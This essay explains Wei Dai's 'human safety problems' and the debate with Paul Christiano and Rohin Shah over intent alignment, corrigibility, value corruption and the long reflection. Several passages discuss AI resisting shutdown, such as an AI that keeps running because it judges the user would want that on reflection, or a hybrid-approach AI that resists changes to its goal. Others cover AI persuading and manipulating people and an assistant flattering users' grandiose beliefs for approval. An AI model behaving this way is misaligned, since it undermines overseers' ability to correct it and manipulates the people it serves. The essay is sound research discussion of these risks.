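# Replies to Wei Dai's human safety problems: intent alignment, corrigibility and the long reflection

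## Why Wei Dai thinks aligned AI is not enough

AI alignment studies how to build artificial intelligence whose aims fit those of the people it works for. In two short posts from December 2018, Wei Dai argued that the people are a hazard too, while most work in the field treats the machine as the dangerous part. Dai is a computer engineer known for work on cryptography, cryptocurrency, AI safety and decision theory, according to the interview page for Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* (2026).

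Dai calls the ways in which people themselves are unsafe *human safety problems*. A person's values may give bad answers in unfamiliar situations, or someone may manipulate the person into new values. An AI that faithfully serves such a person will act on the bad answers or the new values. Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, two alignment researchers, replied that people should still first build AI that tries to help them, or that they can keep correcting, because it leaves them able to work out the remaining problems. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a *long reflection*, a possibly very long period in which a secure humanity works out what to value before it takes irreversible steps.

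Dai remains unconvinced. His list of neglected problems in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025) still includes AI giving people power that corrupts them, and AI manipulating people. In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), he writes that humans cannot safely build powerful AI, oversee it or serve as its alignment target. He counts the belief that aligned or corrigible AI would be safe enough as another human flaw.

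### What "aligned" and "corrigible" mean

An AI is *intent aligned* if it is trying to do what its user or operator wants, as Christiano put it in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research. The definition concerns motive and leaves out skill. An assistant who buys someone apples, wrongly thinking they prefer them to oranges, still counts as aligned because the assistant was trying to help.

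Soares et al. (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an AI *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators step in to correct it, even though rational agents have default incentives to resist shutdown or changes to their preferences. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, calls a goal corrigible if it gives the AI no incentive to avoid proper updates or shutdown. Christiano uses the word more broadly, for an AI that also keeps people informed and in control.

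The human in these definitions may be the *overseer*, who trains and supervises the AI, or the *user*, for whom it then works. Neither definition sets a standard for either person. If the user wants the wrong thing, or the overseer's corrections make things worse, an AI can satisfy both definitions and the outcome can still be terrible. "What the user wants" could instead mean the user's *preferences-on-reflection*, which are what they would want after good deliberation rather than what they say now. The AI would then have to estimate where good deliberation would lead, and its main evidence would be a person whose deliberation may already be going wrong.

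### The analogy with machine learning

Dai's argument starts from a familiar weakness of machine learning. An image classifier is tested on the same kind of examples it learned from, so a good score is weak evidence of how it will handle other kinds. If a classifier trained only on photographs of sunny streets is then used in fog, its accuracy can collapse. This change in inputs is called a *distributional shift*. *Adversarial examples*, a worse problem, are inputs that someone has searched for because the system gets them wrong, often pictures with changes too small for a person to notice.

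In Dai's view, people consist at least partly of similar modules, which nobody designed with much foresight. Human values formed in a narrow range of circumstances, and nobody knows how they perform outside it. Dai had earlier thought of human failures as something like software bugs, which cause bad behaviour in rare cases. The analogy led him to the darker view that people probably behave sensibly only within a small, hard-to-define region of possible situations and often behave badly outside it.

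That is a much stronger claim than "people make mistakes", and Dai infers it from the likeness; he reports no experiment. He does suggest that Nazism, cults and conspiracy theories are cases where some people have already exploited the weakness in others. (Shah doubts that the analogy holds as well for careful explicit reasoning as it does for snap judgment.)

A reader of the posts raised a more basic difficulty. An image classifier can be wrong because there is a fact about what the picture shows, but it is unclear how someone's values could be wrong if those values are themselves the standard. Dai admitted that he had no formal answer. He appealed instead to the intuition, which is hard to dismiss, that some values are more arbitrary than others. A value that a person learned as a child in familiar surroundings, or one with a deep philosophical justification, seems less arbitrary than one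 caused by a cosmic ray striking the brain. A mind's verdict in a situation far outside its experience looks more like the value caused by the cosmic ray, and Dai sees no reason to treat it as the person's real values and maximize it.

### Corruption by accident

*Value corruption* is a change in someone's values that they would reject on good reflection. Dai describes several ways a helpful AI might cause it unintentionally. The AI might give people so much power, or put them in such novel situations, that their moral development cannot keep up. It might offer options that some part of human motivation cannot resist, such as far more compelling versions of today's video games and social media. It might try to find out what its user likes most, and a powerful search for whatever wins the strongest approval is also a search for adversarial examples, cases in which the user approves of something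 by mistake. Or the user might ask for moral arguments and receive one that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

Dai thinks that, by default, AI will advance technologies such as new addictions faster than it advances anyone's understanding of how to handle them safely, though he grants that people would invent new addictions without any AI. As a toy example, he imagines a world without nuclear weapons where someone builds an aligned AI that is superb at weapons design and only slightly better than people at everything else. Everyone would prefer that nobody develop the weapons, but once more than one nation has the AI, weapons design advances faster than every other kind of thinking and the world's prospects get worse.

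He suspects that several real approaches to alignment have a similar bias, which he describes using the polynomial hierarchy, a ranking of problems from computer science. Its first level, NP, contains problems whose solutions are quick to check once found. Each higher level adds another layer of the form "for every move there is a reply". Dai worries that these approaches will mostly speed up work that resembles the low levels, while philosophical progress resembles problems higher up or outside the hierarchy.

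Dai gave two reasons to doubt that a very capable AI would notice the danger and take care. First, some users will not worry about corruption, and under some alignment schemes their AI will take no more care than they do. Second, even when a user worries a great deal, the AI will face choices that it cannot make alone, and it will not know how to consult the user without corrupting them. A very conservative AI would then stall or keep choosing poor options that merely seem safe, while a less conservative one might corrupt the user despite trying hard not to.

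### Corruption on purpose

People can use AI to corrupt others' values intentionally. Dai expects a world of many AIs, some unaligned and others loyal to different owners. In such a world, anyone can gain by using AI to push other people's values in a convenient direction, even if the victims lose more than the manipulator gains.

Wei Dai thinks it is easier to manipulate people's values than to defend them. An AI learns a task most readily when success is easy to measure, and an attacker can check whether the target has accepted the new values or started doing things that benefit the attacker. The defender has no such measure. A message that changes your mind may be manipulation or an argument you needed to hear, and it is unclear how to teach a machine the difference. Cutting off all outside contact to prevent manipulation would mean cutting off other people too, since they might be passing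 on what an AI had told them, and a person who hears from nobody has little chance of growing morally.

Isolation also harms some people far less than others. Someone who is sure of a simple goal can tell an AI to block every message that might change it and lose nothing by their own standards, while someone with complicated values and real moral doubt has to keep listening. The contest therefore favours the people who doubt least. Dai considered whether AIs might end it by cooperating, perhaps by merging in a way that each side could verify. He expects the terms of any merger to reflect the balance of power beforehand, which by default would put people with more doubt at a disadvantage. He also thinks the temptation to manipulate others extends beyond malicious people. He wrote that he might be willing to manipulate someone whose values are very likely wrong, especially if that person were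 trying to manipulate him.

The case that attack is easy looks solid, but the case that defence is hard is weaker, because a defence might stop most manipulation even without a general test for it. Dai himself called the asymmetry "apparent". He has not grown more hopeful since. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he wrote that defence against AI persuasion may require solving *metaphilosophy*, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it correct, and that this may take at least several decades.

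### The game that evolves creatures

Another reader trusted instinct more than reflection. The reader argued that a grand theory of society may imply that a whole class of people has to die, and that a gut feeling against killing so many stops the theorist. Dai replied with an example.

Suppose you are playing a game on a very powerful computer and discover that it has accidentally evolved a species of seemingly sentient creatures. Is it okay to shut the game down? Is it okay if you save its state first, and does it matter whether you ever plan to resume it? What if you can't save it but could recreate the same creatures from a pseudorandom seed, the number that determines all the game's chance events? What if copies of the game with identical creatures will keep running forever elsewhere in the galaxy, or if two copies are running on your computer and you want to close one? Do you owe the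 creatures protection from suffering, or happier lives than they would naturally have?

Gut feelings about killing developed in a world where death is final and nobody has a duplicate, so they aren't adapted to saved states and seeds. A player may well have strong feelings here, but they are poor evidence about what is right.

Never shutting the game down seems to be the cautious policy, but it also carries a risk. If shutting it down is permissible, keeping it running may waste a great deal of computing power that could have created more value in some other way. Either choice is a bet on an unsolved question about what matters. An aligned AI that asks the player for instructions will be told to make one of these bets, and has no reason to trust that instruction. Dai conceded that reflection goes wrong pretty often too, and came to think of gut feeling and explicit reasoning as checks on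 each other. He saw no option except to learn to reflect better, with help from AI where possible.

### Two technical suggestions

Dai concluded that AI designers have an obligation not to assume that people are safe, and to ask whether a design makes human safety problems worse. He made two suggestions about what to build.

One approach is to solve metaphilosophy. If researchers understood what people are doing in philosophy as well as they understand what people are doing in mathematics, they could build that understanding into an AI so that it could tell a good argument from a merely persuasive one. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai describes philosophy as humanity's slow, general-purpose way of coping with distributional shift. Where a learned system extrapolates with misplaced confidence, people sometimes notice that a question is strange, feel confused, and start to argue.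 A proof settles an argument in mathematics, but there may be no number of rounds that is sure to settle one in philosophy, and some philosophical arguments have run for thousands of years.

Dai sees obstacles to training an AI to imitate philosophers. Dai splits philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and updating a hidden mental state that changes how one proposes and evaluates. Machine learning might capture the evaluating, and engineers could then search for the arguments that score best. But there is little data on how people come up with new ideas, and nobody can observe the hidden state. A reader proposed building many models of philosophical reasoning and checking them against human reasoning and against each other. Dai replied that the models could fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody would test because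 nobody yet knows they exist.

The other suggestion, which Dai calls the hybrid approach, is meant to repair corruption after it has happened. It relies on *idealized humans*, hypothetical people who reason in a safe setting and meet new experiences only when they are ready for them. Dai's example is a group of emulated human brains in a familiar and supportive virtual environment, out of reach of manipulators. The AI's final goal refers to the values these people would settle on. Simulating them would take far too much computing power, so the designers give the AI a hint that learning from actual people is a good means to that goal for now. If the actual people later become corrupt, the AI may by then be powerful enough to stop relying on them and work out what to do directly from its final goal.

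Real people might all be corrupted in the same direction, with no disagreement to reveal the problem, so Dai wants the AI to guard against them from early on and to resist any attempt they make to change its final goal. An AI like that is not corrigible in the sense of Soares et al. This is a serious drawback, because if its designers described the idealized humans badly, the AI would resist anyone who tried to correct the description.

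### Five routes to a good future

Dai set these ideas in a wider argument in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, a post of February 2019. A good long-term future, he argued, seems to require right answers to many hard philosophical questions, and he knew of five ways to get them even if everything else about the AI goes well:

1. People solve the important problems in advance and program the answers into the AI.
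2. People solve metaphilosophy and program that in, so that the AI can solve the problems itself.
3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from people, or uses simulated people to solve the problems.
4. Everyone agrees to stop technological progress some time after AI arrives but before space colonization, and humanity spends thousands or millions of years on a long reflection, perhaps with help from AI.
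5. AIs are corrigible to their users. Some users care about getting philosophy right, and their AIs keep them safe and win them a fair share of the universe until they have solved the problems. Enough users care for the future to be mostly good, and ignorance causes no disaster in the meantime.

The hybrid approach is a version of route 3. Given human safety problems, competition and the difficulty of coordinating, Dai found it hard to see any of the five routes working without something going wrong. One commenter called this an argument from lack of imagination. Dai replied that a problem is more likely to be difficult if people have worked on it for some time and every plausible approach still looks difficult. That seems fair, though it isn't proof. Another commenter asked whether a pretty good future, rather than the best possible one, might need much less philosophy. Dai thought there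 was a significant chance of that, but that it would be unwise to rely on it.

Dai started with only the first three routes. Other people suggested routes 4 and 5, and he wrote that these additions made him slightly more optimistic. He thought he got the time scale for route 4 from an interview with MacAskill. Route 5 is close to what Christiano and Shah defend, and Dai wrote about human safety problems partly to show them how hard it would be to keep those users safe for as long as the philosophy takes.

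## Paul Christiano's case for solving intent alignment first

In comments on Dai's 2018 posts, Christiano accepted most of what Dai had said about people. He agreed that people behave badly on some inputs, and that deliberating correctly is hard, much harder than manipulating someone's values. He expected the remedies to look quite different from those for flaws in machine learning, so he had never given much weight to Dai's analogy between the two. He called their remaining disagreement mild and quantitative. It was about how much each problem matters and how much progress extra work on it would bring.

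Christiano saw little ambiguity about what he himself should work on. He was one of the main people developing what he thought was the most plausible approach to intent alignment, and he had built up intuitions about it that would be hard to pass on. This explains his choice but doesn't give anyone else a reason to rank the problems as he does. To justify that ranking, he needed to explain what aligned AI would do for people whose values and judgment are still shaky.

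### Overseers and users

Christiano's approach at the time was *iterated distillation and amplification*. A person answers hard questions with the help of AI assistants, and engineers train a faster AI to reproduce what the person and assistants do together. That AI then becomes the assistant for the next round of harder questions.

People have two separate roles in this scheme. Overseers train the AI, because nobody understands corrigible reasoning well enough to program it directly. If theorists did, overseers would not be needed. Users are the people the finished AI works for. The AI has to help them get what they "really" want, and only the users have the evidence of what that is.

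Christiano counted the overseers' failings as part of intent alignment. Designers can train overseers to fail less often, and can arrange the work so that the remaining failures do little harm. But a well-trained overseer cannot replace the user, whose wants the AI is supposed to serve. For users, he suggested studying how to deliberate well and which pressures corrupt values, and building AI that is better at helping people clarify what they want. The designers of potentially manipulative technologies could choose safer default settings. Unusually wise people could also try to gain more influence by acquiring resources or earning trust. He expected AI to eventually do most of the thinking about these problems, but warned that a lot of damage could happen first.

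Dai noticed that Christiano's earlier essay on corrigibility involved only one person, who trained the AI, corrected it and supplied its preferences. In that essay, an AI with a rough idea of its overseer's preferences also knows that the overseer wants the idea to be more accurate, so it helps improve it. Dai asked whether this still worked if the overseer and the user were different people. Christiano said he pictured the overseer as something like a Google engineer and the user as a visitor to Google's website. The engineer trains the AI to answer questions such as what an agent should do to be corrigible to Alice, the user. He admitted that the result would be imperfect because the engineers' motives are imperfect. Dai doubted that "corrigible" was the right word, since Google will not let Alice modify its AI or switch it off. He suggested "helpful to the extent allowed by Google policies"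 instead.

### Keeping 99% of the influence

In 2019 Christiano argued that aligned AI could help people keep their share of influence even if they do not yet know what they want. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. If the people are divided into 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources and as good at gaining influence as the AI, each group can expect to end up with the same share as the AI, so together they would keep 99%. Christiano credited this argument to Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher.

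Christiano's case depends on what he called the *strategy-stealing assumption*, a name that comes from game theory. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that wins them about as much *flexible influence*, meaning influence they can decide how to use later. An aligned AI would look for good plans in the same way as the unaligned one, without having to watch it and copy its moves, and any money it made would go to the people instead.

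Without intent alignment, the assumption fails. If every smart AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips, building one serves only people who want paperclips. Intent alignment lets people who are confused about their values keep their share of the future while they think. Christiano could therefore set a more modest goal than building an AI that knows what is good.

He did not think the assumption was strictly true, and he listed eleven ways it could fail, starting with alignment itself. If people spend only a tenth of their resources on the long run while the AI spends everything, the AI could end up with about 10% of the influence instead of 1%. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release a plague, but people cannot copy this threat because they are the ones who would die. Two other items resemble Dai's problem of deliberate corruption. If an AI pursues "whatever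 Paul wants", an attacker only has to change what Paul wants. And if it is easier to talk people into a simple ideology than into complicated values, people with complicated values cannot copy that strategy.

Christiano still considered the assumption a good enough approximation to act on, partly because a majority can often stop a dangerous minority. One reviewer found the same list persuasive evidence that the assumption is mostly false. Another reader objected that some strategies, such as wiping out the other side, work only for whoever moves first. Shah agreed that people would probably keep their 99% if they had solved alignment and were not fighting each other. He was less sure how the world would reach that point, since he usually worried about futures in which people deploy AI without having solved alignment.

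### The user's mistakes and the shutdown button

Dai thought an AI could not defer to people and also keep up with rivals that don't defer. Users make mistakes that an ideal strategist would avoid, and an AI that goes along with those mistakes will lose ground, especially if unaligned AIs are looking for them. He compared this to playing chess against a superhuman AI. You know that your opponent is getting into better positions, but your only option is to hand every move to an AI of your own that simply plays to win.

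Christiano replied that the AI he had in mind would follow broader wishes than Dai supposed. The user's wish would be more like "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of the company", and a natural plan would be to get into a good position and ask the user later. The AI would not start a car company just because its user had heard that car companies are profitable. Dai found this hard to reconcile with Christiano's earlier writing, in which an AI learns, for example, that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Christiano seemed to him to use "short-term preferences" narrowly when arguing that the AI would be safe and broadly when arguing that it would be competitive.

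Christiano answered that the narrow versions were only for a step in training, and that corrigibility concerns short-term preferences-on-reflection. Users often cannot tell whether they are in control, so a wish to stay in control has to mean control as they would judge it if they understood the situation.

This gives the AI room to outplay its user, but Dai saw a problem with shutdown. Corrigibility was originally meant to let someone stop an AI by pressing a physical button. If the AI believes, rightly or wrongly, that its user would on reflection want it to keep running, it will resist an attempt to switch it off. Christiano granted that people's preferences-on-reflection might favour an AI that is not corrigible, and said designers might want to enforce corrigibility anyway, for robustness. Without enforcement, he hoped the AI would either be corrigible or do something that people would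 like even better on reflection. Otherwise it would be making a predictable mistake about their preferences, which an AI smart enough to follow this argument might avoid.

Dai replied that this assumes the AI can learn how to extrapolate someone's reflection, and can start from the right person in the right state of mind. The AI might correctly learn that its user wants corrigibility today, but get the reflection wrong and conclude that the user would not want it after thinking. Christiano agreed that the AI must still be trying to do the right thing, that nobody has a clear definition of the right thing, and that this looked like the main way to fail, and the exchange stopped about there. In a parallel thread, Christiano wrote that he would probably not have time to engage much more, and Dai posted a summary for him to come back to.

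Enforcement looks like the better answer to the shutdown problem. An AI can run a company on its best guess about what its user would want on reflection, and still stop when the user presses the button. If people rarely press the button, obeying it makes the AI only slightly less competitive. But the button gives rivals a reason to talk the user into pressing it, so the user's resistance to manipulation matters again.

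### Alice and Bob

By 2021 Christiano was describing intent alignment as one step towards a broader goal he called decoupling deliberation from competition. Deliberation is people thinking about what they want, learning from each other and resolving their disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars, and it pushes people towards whichever beliefs and machines help them win.

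Suppose Alice and Bob are rivals. They could pause their competition until they have worked out what they want, but they would have to halt economic development as well as fighting, because growth during the pause can give one of them an advantage later. Christiano thought such a pause too uncertain to rely on. They could instead compete first and deliberate afterward, but years of conflict would change them both.

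With aligned AI, Alice and Bob can instead each hand the competition over to an AI that makes money, fights wars if necessary and keeps its owner safe. Meanwhile, they take as long as they need to work out what they want, then tell their AIs how to use the influence the AIs have gained. The competition continues, but it no longer shapes what Alice and Bob come to value. If the AIs were misaligned, however, Alice and Bob's best way to compete would be to empower machines that have their own goals.

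In his Alignment Newsletter summary of the proposal, Shah focused first on persuasion. He wrote that if everyone uses powerful persuasion technology, a mix of effective tools could determine humanity's values, which is especially bad if persuading people has little to do with seeking the truth. According to his summary, decoupling works if the AIs are competent enough to shield people from the competition.

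A reader of Christiano's post doubted that they could. In a strange enough situation, Alice may not know what she wants her AI to do, and the AI may be unable to infer it. She would then have to deliberate during the contest, which the scheme was meant to prevent. The reader expected arms races and new technology to keep producing such situations until the people were overwhelmed.

Christiano discussed persuasion in an appendix that he said was largely inspired by Dai's comments and their conversations. He did not think intent alignment addresses the problem, and he was not sure there was any clean answer. In his example, Alice and Bob need to talk to settle their differences, learn things and stay sane, but the same conversations let each mislead the other and play on the other's fears. Each also has a motive to become smarter faster, even if both would rather take it slowly.

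Christiano had some partial remedies, though he expected them to be messy. Alice and Bob could deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time, but they would then learn nothing from each other. They might also find it hard to meet again, because either could have turned hostile in the meantime. Alternatively, they could agree early on not to race ahead or use certain kinds of manipulation, and whole communities could adopt similar rules.

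Dai replied that in a sane civilization many people would already be studying how to define manipulation and enforce such agreements, but almost nobody was. If such work succeeded, he thought, it might not be necessary to solve metaphilosophy just to prevent the losses from bad deliberation. Christiano remained more optimistic than Dai and still gave these problems lower priority. But although he argued for solving alignment first, he rated the value lost to bad deliberation as comparable in importance to AI alignment, and guessed that it received 10 to 100 times less investment.

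### How persuasive AI already is

When Christiano wrote this, there was little evidence about how well AI could persuade people in conversation, but now there is a good deal. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

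The strongest opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. They moved participants 8.3 points further than the control conversation did, and the AI moved participants another 4.6 points beyond that. After 43 of the debaters practised against the same AI, it still beat them by 4.1 points.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human-length messages at human speed, it made about 12 and did only as well as the coached debaters. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Most of the effect faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten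 months later.

Dai had argued that manipulation is easy to learn because an attacker can measure success. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tried something very similar in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind, had a chatbot draft at least 12 replies at every turn, and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open-source models. One small model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. The share of accurate claims fell by about 2 percentage points.

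These results support Christiano's concession. The AIs were doing what their operators wanted, so intent alignment would not have protected the people they were talking to. The results are weaker evidence for Dai's more frightening scenario, in which AI changes what people fundamentally value. The participants changed their opinions about policy, and only a little of the change lasted. The experimenters also didn't give them their own AI to check the claims, which is the kind of protection Alice would have.

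Alice and Bob could also apply the idea of the slowed-down AI through a rule that limits how much and how fast each other's AIs write to them. They could check and enforce this limit without having to define manipulation. Even then, they would face a tireless persuader as good as a coached champion debater.

### Which problems to solve first

Christiano could accept all this and still put alignment first. Dai challenged that ordering in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). He calls a safety problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and so are unlikely to deploy an AI, or allow others to, while the problem looks unsolved. An *illegible* problem is obscure or falls into a common blind spot, so they may deploy the AI or allow its deployment anyway. Solving a legible problem can therefore bring deployment forward and leave less time to solve the illegible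 ones. Dai concluded that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value for preventing existential catastrophe, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

Dai sketched Christiano's likely answer in a footnote, which is that aligning today's models may be a necessary step towards the less legible problem of aligning far more capable ones. Work such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, could then be worthwhile for what researchers learn from it. Dai would respond by asking whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. Human safety problems are an obvious candidate.

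Several readers doubted that leaders would wait even for legible problems to be solved. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Dai replied that his argument still applies to whichever problems are likely to delay deployment. His argument then holds, but it covers fewer problems. If leaders deploy AI regardless, few problems delay deployment, and solving the others does not shorten the time before it.

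Another reader argued that researchers make the most progress on a problem once it is legible, because they can then run experiments on it. A third reader thought most of Dai's philosophical problems could wait until people have built advanced AI, provided it is corrigible, a view close to Christiano's. But the same reader cautioned that someone has to decide when and how to correct the AI, and that public pressure could replace right answers with wrong ones.

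In the most useful reply to *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, a reader quoted a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher. Shlegeris chooses his projects by imagining a company that is close to deploying transformative AI and handling alignment as sensibly as it can, then asking what research done now would improve its plan. The reader suggested that both camps want to work on problems that decision-makers have not yet noticed, but disagree about which ones decision-makers will notice in time. Dai is most pessimistic about philosophical mistakes, which may never become obvious, whereas a misbehaving model may become hard to ignore as it grows more capable. After listing his examples in *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, he wrote that it was hard not to feel some hopelessness about making them all legible to the people who matter.

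The order of work matters most if advanced AI arrives soon. A failure of intent alignment could make humans lose control of the future before corrupted values have time to ruin it, which is a strong reason to work on alignment first.

But a short deadline also leaves little time to make the hidden problems visible, let alone solve them. In the discussion of legibility, Dai wrote that humanity clearly should not attempt the transition to advanced AI now. He would stop AI development, search patiently for the important considerations everyone is still missing, and only then go ahead.

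## Rohin Shah's case for corrigible AI with careful overseers

Shah hoped to improve people themselves, or at least the ones who supervise AI, whereas Christiano's plan protects people while they work out what they want. In December 2018 Shah reviewed Dai's two posts in his weekly newsletter on alignment research. He was glad Dai had written them and thought the problems Dai raised were real and neglected. He presented his criticisms as disagreements about how to solve those problems.

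Shah doubted that anyone could build a safe AI without relying on people to make philosophical progress themselves. People have tried for thousands of years to work out what is good and still don't agree. He was pessimistic that an AI could do better and get it right on the first try without human feedback. He preferred to train the AI's supervisors until they no longer had the problems Dai described, which might mean teaching them to be more cautious and more humble about their beliefs and values. He wrote that this approach appealed to him because it would make the technical problem of alignment seem a lot easier.

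Dai replied that thousands of years of human thought amount to a tiny fraction of the computation the universe could do, so they are weak evidence about what an AI could achieve. He wanted researchers to solve metaphilosophy so that an AI could work out for itself what is good, without anyone having to write it down. Shah's objection is weaker against giving an AI a method than against programming a finished moral theory into it, where it is strong. Still, Dai was pessimistic too, because he expected that someone would probably build an unsafe AI before anyone had time to develop the method.

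Shah also criticized Dai's idealized humans at first. He would often trust real people with something at stake over idealized people reasoning from a safe distance. His example was the writer Christopher Hitchens, who considered waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique until he let someone do it to him. Shah withdrew the criticism after Christiano and Dai pointed out that idealized people can choose any experience they think would improve their views.

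Shah returned to Dai's posts a week later in *Alignment Newsletter 38*, but discussed only deliberate corruption. He had asked why anyone should single it out when competing superintelligent AIs could do so many other bad things. Dai had answered that such AIs might cooperate well enough to avoid most of those other harms, on terms that favour people with simple values. Shah found this plausible but wasn't confident either way.

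### Choosing and training the overseers

When Christiano distinguished overseers from users, Shah confirmed that he had been talking only about overseers. Dai asked whether a small group of highly trained overseers would then act as gatekeepers for all AI and refuse requests for technologies that people were not ready for. Shah said that was basically right, though he did not picture them refusing requests one by one. Each AI would learn how its overseers think, so it would consider whether people were ready for a technology before handing it over. This works only if the overseers would make a similar decision themselves.

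Shah gave few details of the training. When Dai asked how anyone could train a person out of one of these problems, Shah said that good habits of reasoning would help somewhat, but that he mostly hadn't been thinking of such situations. He returned to the subject in February 2019 while discussing HCH, an imaginary scheme related to iterated amplification. In HCH, a person answers a hard question by passing parts of it to copies of themselves, who can do the same, without limit. The answer depends heavily on which person the scheme copies, who could be an untrained online worker or someone AI researchers had taught to answer questions corrigibly. William Saunders, who drew this comparison, thought the trained person distinctly more likely to be safe. Shah strongly agreed that improving the human in such schemes could make them significantly safer.

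That is a good reason to train overseers, since every copy would share the original's faults. But the training may not cover the faults Dai had in mind, because nobody knows how to test a person's judgment in situations nobody has faced yet. In a 2025 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dai also complained that alignment teams at AI companies have virtually no professional philosophical oversight, and compared this to building a particle collider with engineers and no physicists. A philosopher in the discussion replied that at least a few philosophers were working on alignment at Anthropic.

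### Whom the AI obeys

The longest exchange between Shah and Dai took place in February 2019, in the comments on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. Shah posted a draft of his newsletter entry on it. He was most optimistic about corrigible AI among Dai's five routes to a good future. He thought it would "just work" if enough overseers cared about getting the philosophical questions right, though he was very uncertain because he hadn't thought about it enough.

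Dai objected that this route also needs solutions to accidental and deliberate value corruption. He had not seen anyone sketch a plausible solution to either that didn't depend on solving hard philosophical problems. Shah thought deliberate corruption was mainly a matter of incentives, which policy work might change. He relied on the overseers to address accidental corruption. People who care about philosophy, he argued, will think about how their values might drift, as many AI safety researchers already do. If they tell a corrigible AI about this worry and are risk-averse enough, the AI will take care not to corrupt them. The AI might fail, but he didn't think that was very likely.

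Dai then asked whom the AI would obey. AI companies compete for customers, so they have to give users what they ask for, and a careful overseer doesn't help much if the user is careless. The companies could all agree to keep certain technologies away from users, but they would then have to stop smaller competitors from stealing or reinventing them. Shah replied that AI sold to users would be corrigible to those users, but he hoped most of the power would stay with the overseers. He accepted that users might harm themselves, but expected wider governance to stop them from seriously harming others. He also said he would be quite afraid of a democracy of ordinary users with powerful AI, even if nobody had corrupted their values.

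This answer protects the world from careless users by giving overseers a lot of power, and Dai had already warned that such power could corrupt them. Shah agreed that this was a problem but offered no solution. This is the weakest point in his case, because the plan depends on the overseers staying careful.

### Ordinary users

There is now some evidence about the users this plan leaves free to hurt themselves. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a privacy-preserving method to search 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, for signs that the assistant might be disempowering the user. In some conversations, it enthusiastically confirmed that a user was being persecuted or had a grandiose identity. In others, it passed definitive moral judgment on people who weren't present, or wrote an entire sensitive personal message that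 the user then seemed to send word for word.

Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the sample. They were substantially more common when people discussed relationships or lifestyle. The potential for disempowerment increased over time, and users gave higher approval ratings to conversations where it was greater.

The approval ratings fit Dai's warning about an AI that searches for whatever its user likes most. A company that trained its assistant to win such ratings could make the problem worse without anyone intending harm. But Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for disempowerment, so their figures don't show how many people's values changed, or whether those people would reject the change on reflection. The study also gives Shah some support, because researchers looking across many conversations found a pattern that the users who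 gave the high ratings may never have noticed. A careful overseer could do the same, and train the assistant to behave differently even if its ratings fell somewhat.

### When asking is dangerous

Dai also raised his earlier worry that an AI could corrupt people just by consulting them, which it may have to do often in a fast-moving world. If an AI asks its user whether they would like never to feel grief again, the question may change what the user wants before they have had time to consider it. Even a user as risk-averse as Shah wants may not know which questions are safe to hear.

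Shah answered that these problems exist without AI. A question that would corrupt someone when an AI asks it would presumably also corrupt them if they thought of it themselves. If people need a theory of value corruption, they can develop one with the AI's help while the AI withholds dangerous questions. He conceded that humanity might be doomed anyway, but he did not see why this called for extra effort now.

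This reply is partly convincing, because people don't have to solve everything before they build an AI that can help them, and some decisions can wait. But the AI has to know which questions to hold back, which is much of what it would learn from the missing theory. It could hold back whenever it is unsure, but it would then be less useful than a rival that asks freely. People can think of corrupting questions by themselves, but an AI could produce them far faster.

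Shah asked whether these objections applied equally to Dai's preferred approaches. Dai thought they didn't, because an AI that understood philosophical reasoning, or one that ultimately answered to idealized humans, might be able to undo the corruption once it became powerful enough, perhaps by talking people out of it. Shah suggested that an overseer and a corrigible AI could together develop either approach more easily than people could alone.

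Dai replied that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so if people have made little progress on it by the time they build human-level AI, the AI probably won't help much with it either. He also wanted to give the hybrid approach a head start, because an AI that switched to it later probably wouldn't reverse any corruption that had already happened. Shah saw no reason why neglecting metaphilosophy now would stop an AI from helping with it later. If the worry was that the AI would conclude people didn't care about the subject, he said, they could tell it that they did.

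Neither Shah nor Dai wanted the other's research to stop, but Dai feared that a confident endorsement of corrigibility would discourage people from examining the other routes. Shah wanted to know which parts of metaphilosophy people need before they build powerful AI. Both came to see that the answer depends on how much AI will help with philosophy compared with everything else.

### Will technology pull further ahead of philosophy?

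Technology already advances faster than philosophy, and Shah expected that to continue. He pointed out that AI makes matters worse only if the gap grows faster with AI than it would have without it. He had probably believed in the past that it would, but on reflection he was no longer sure.

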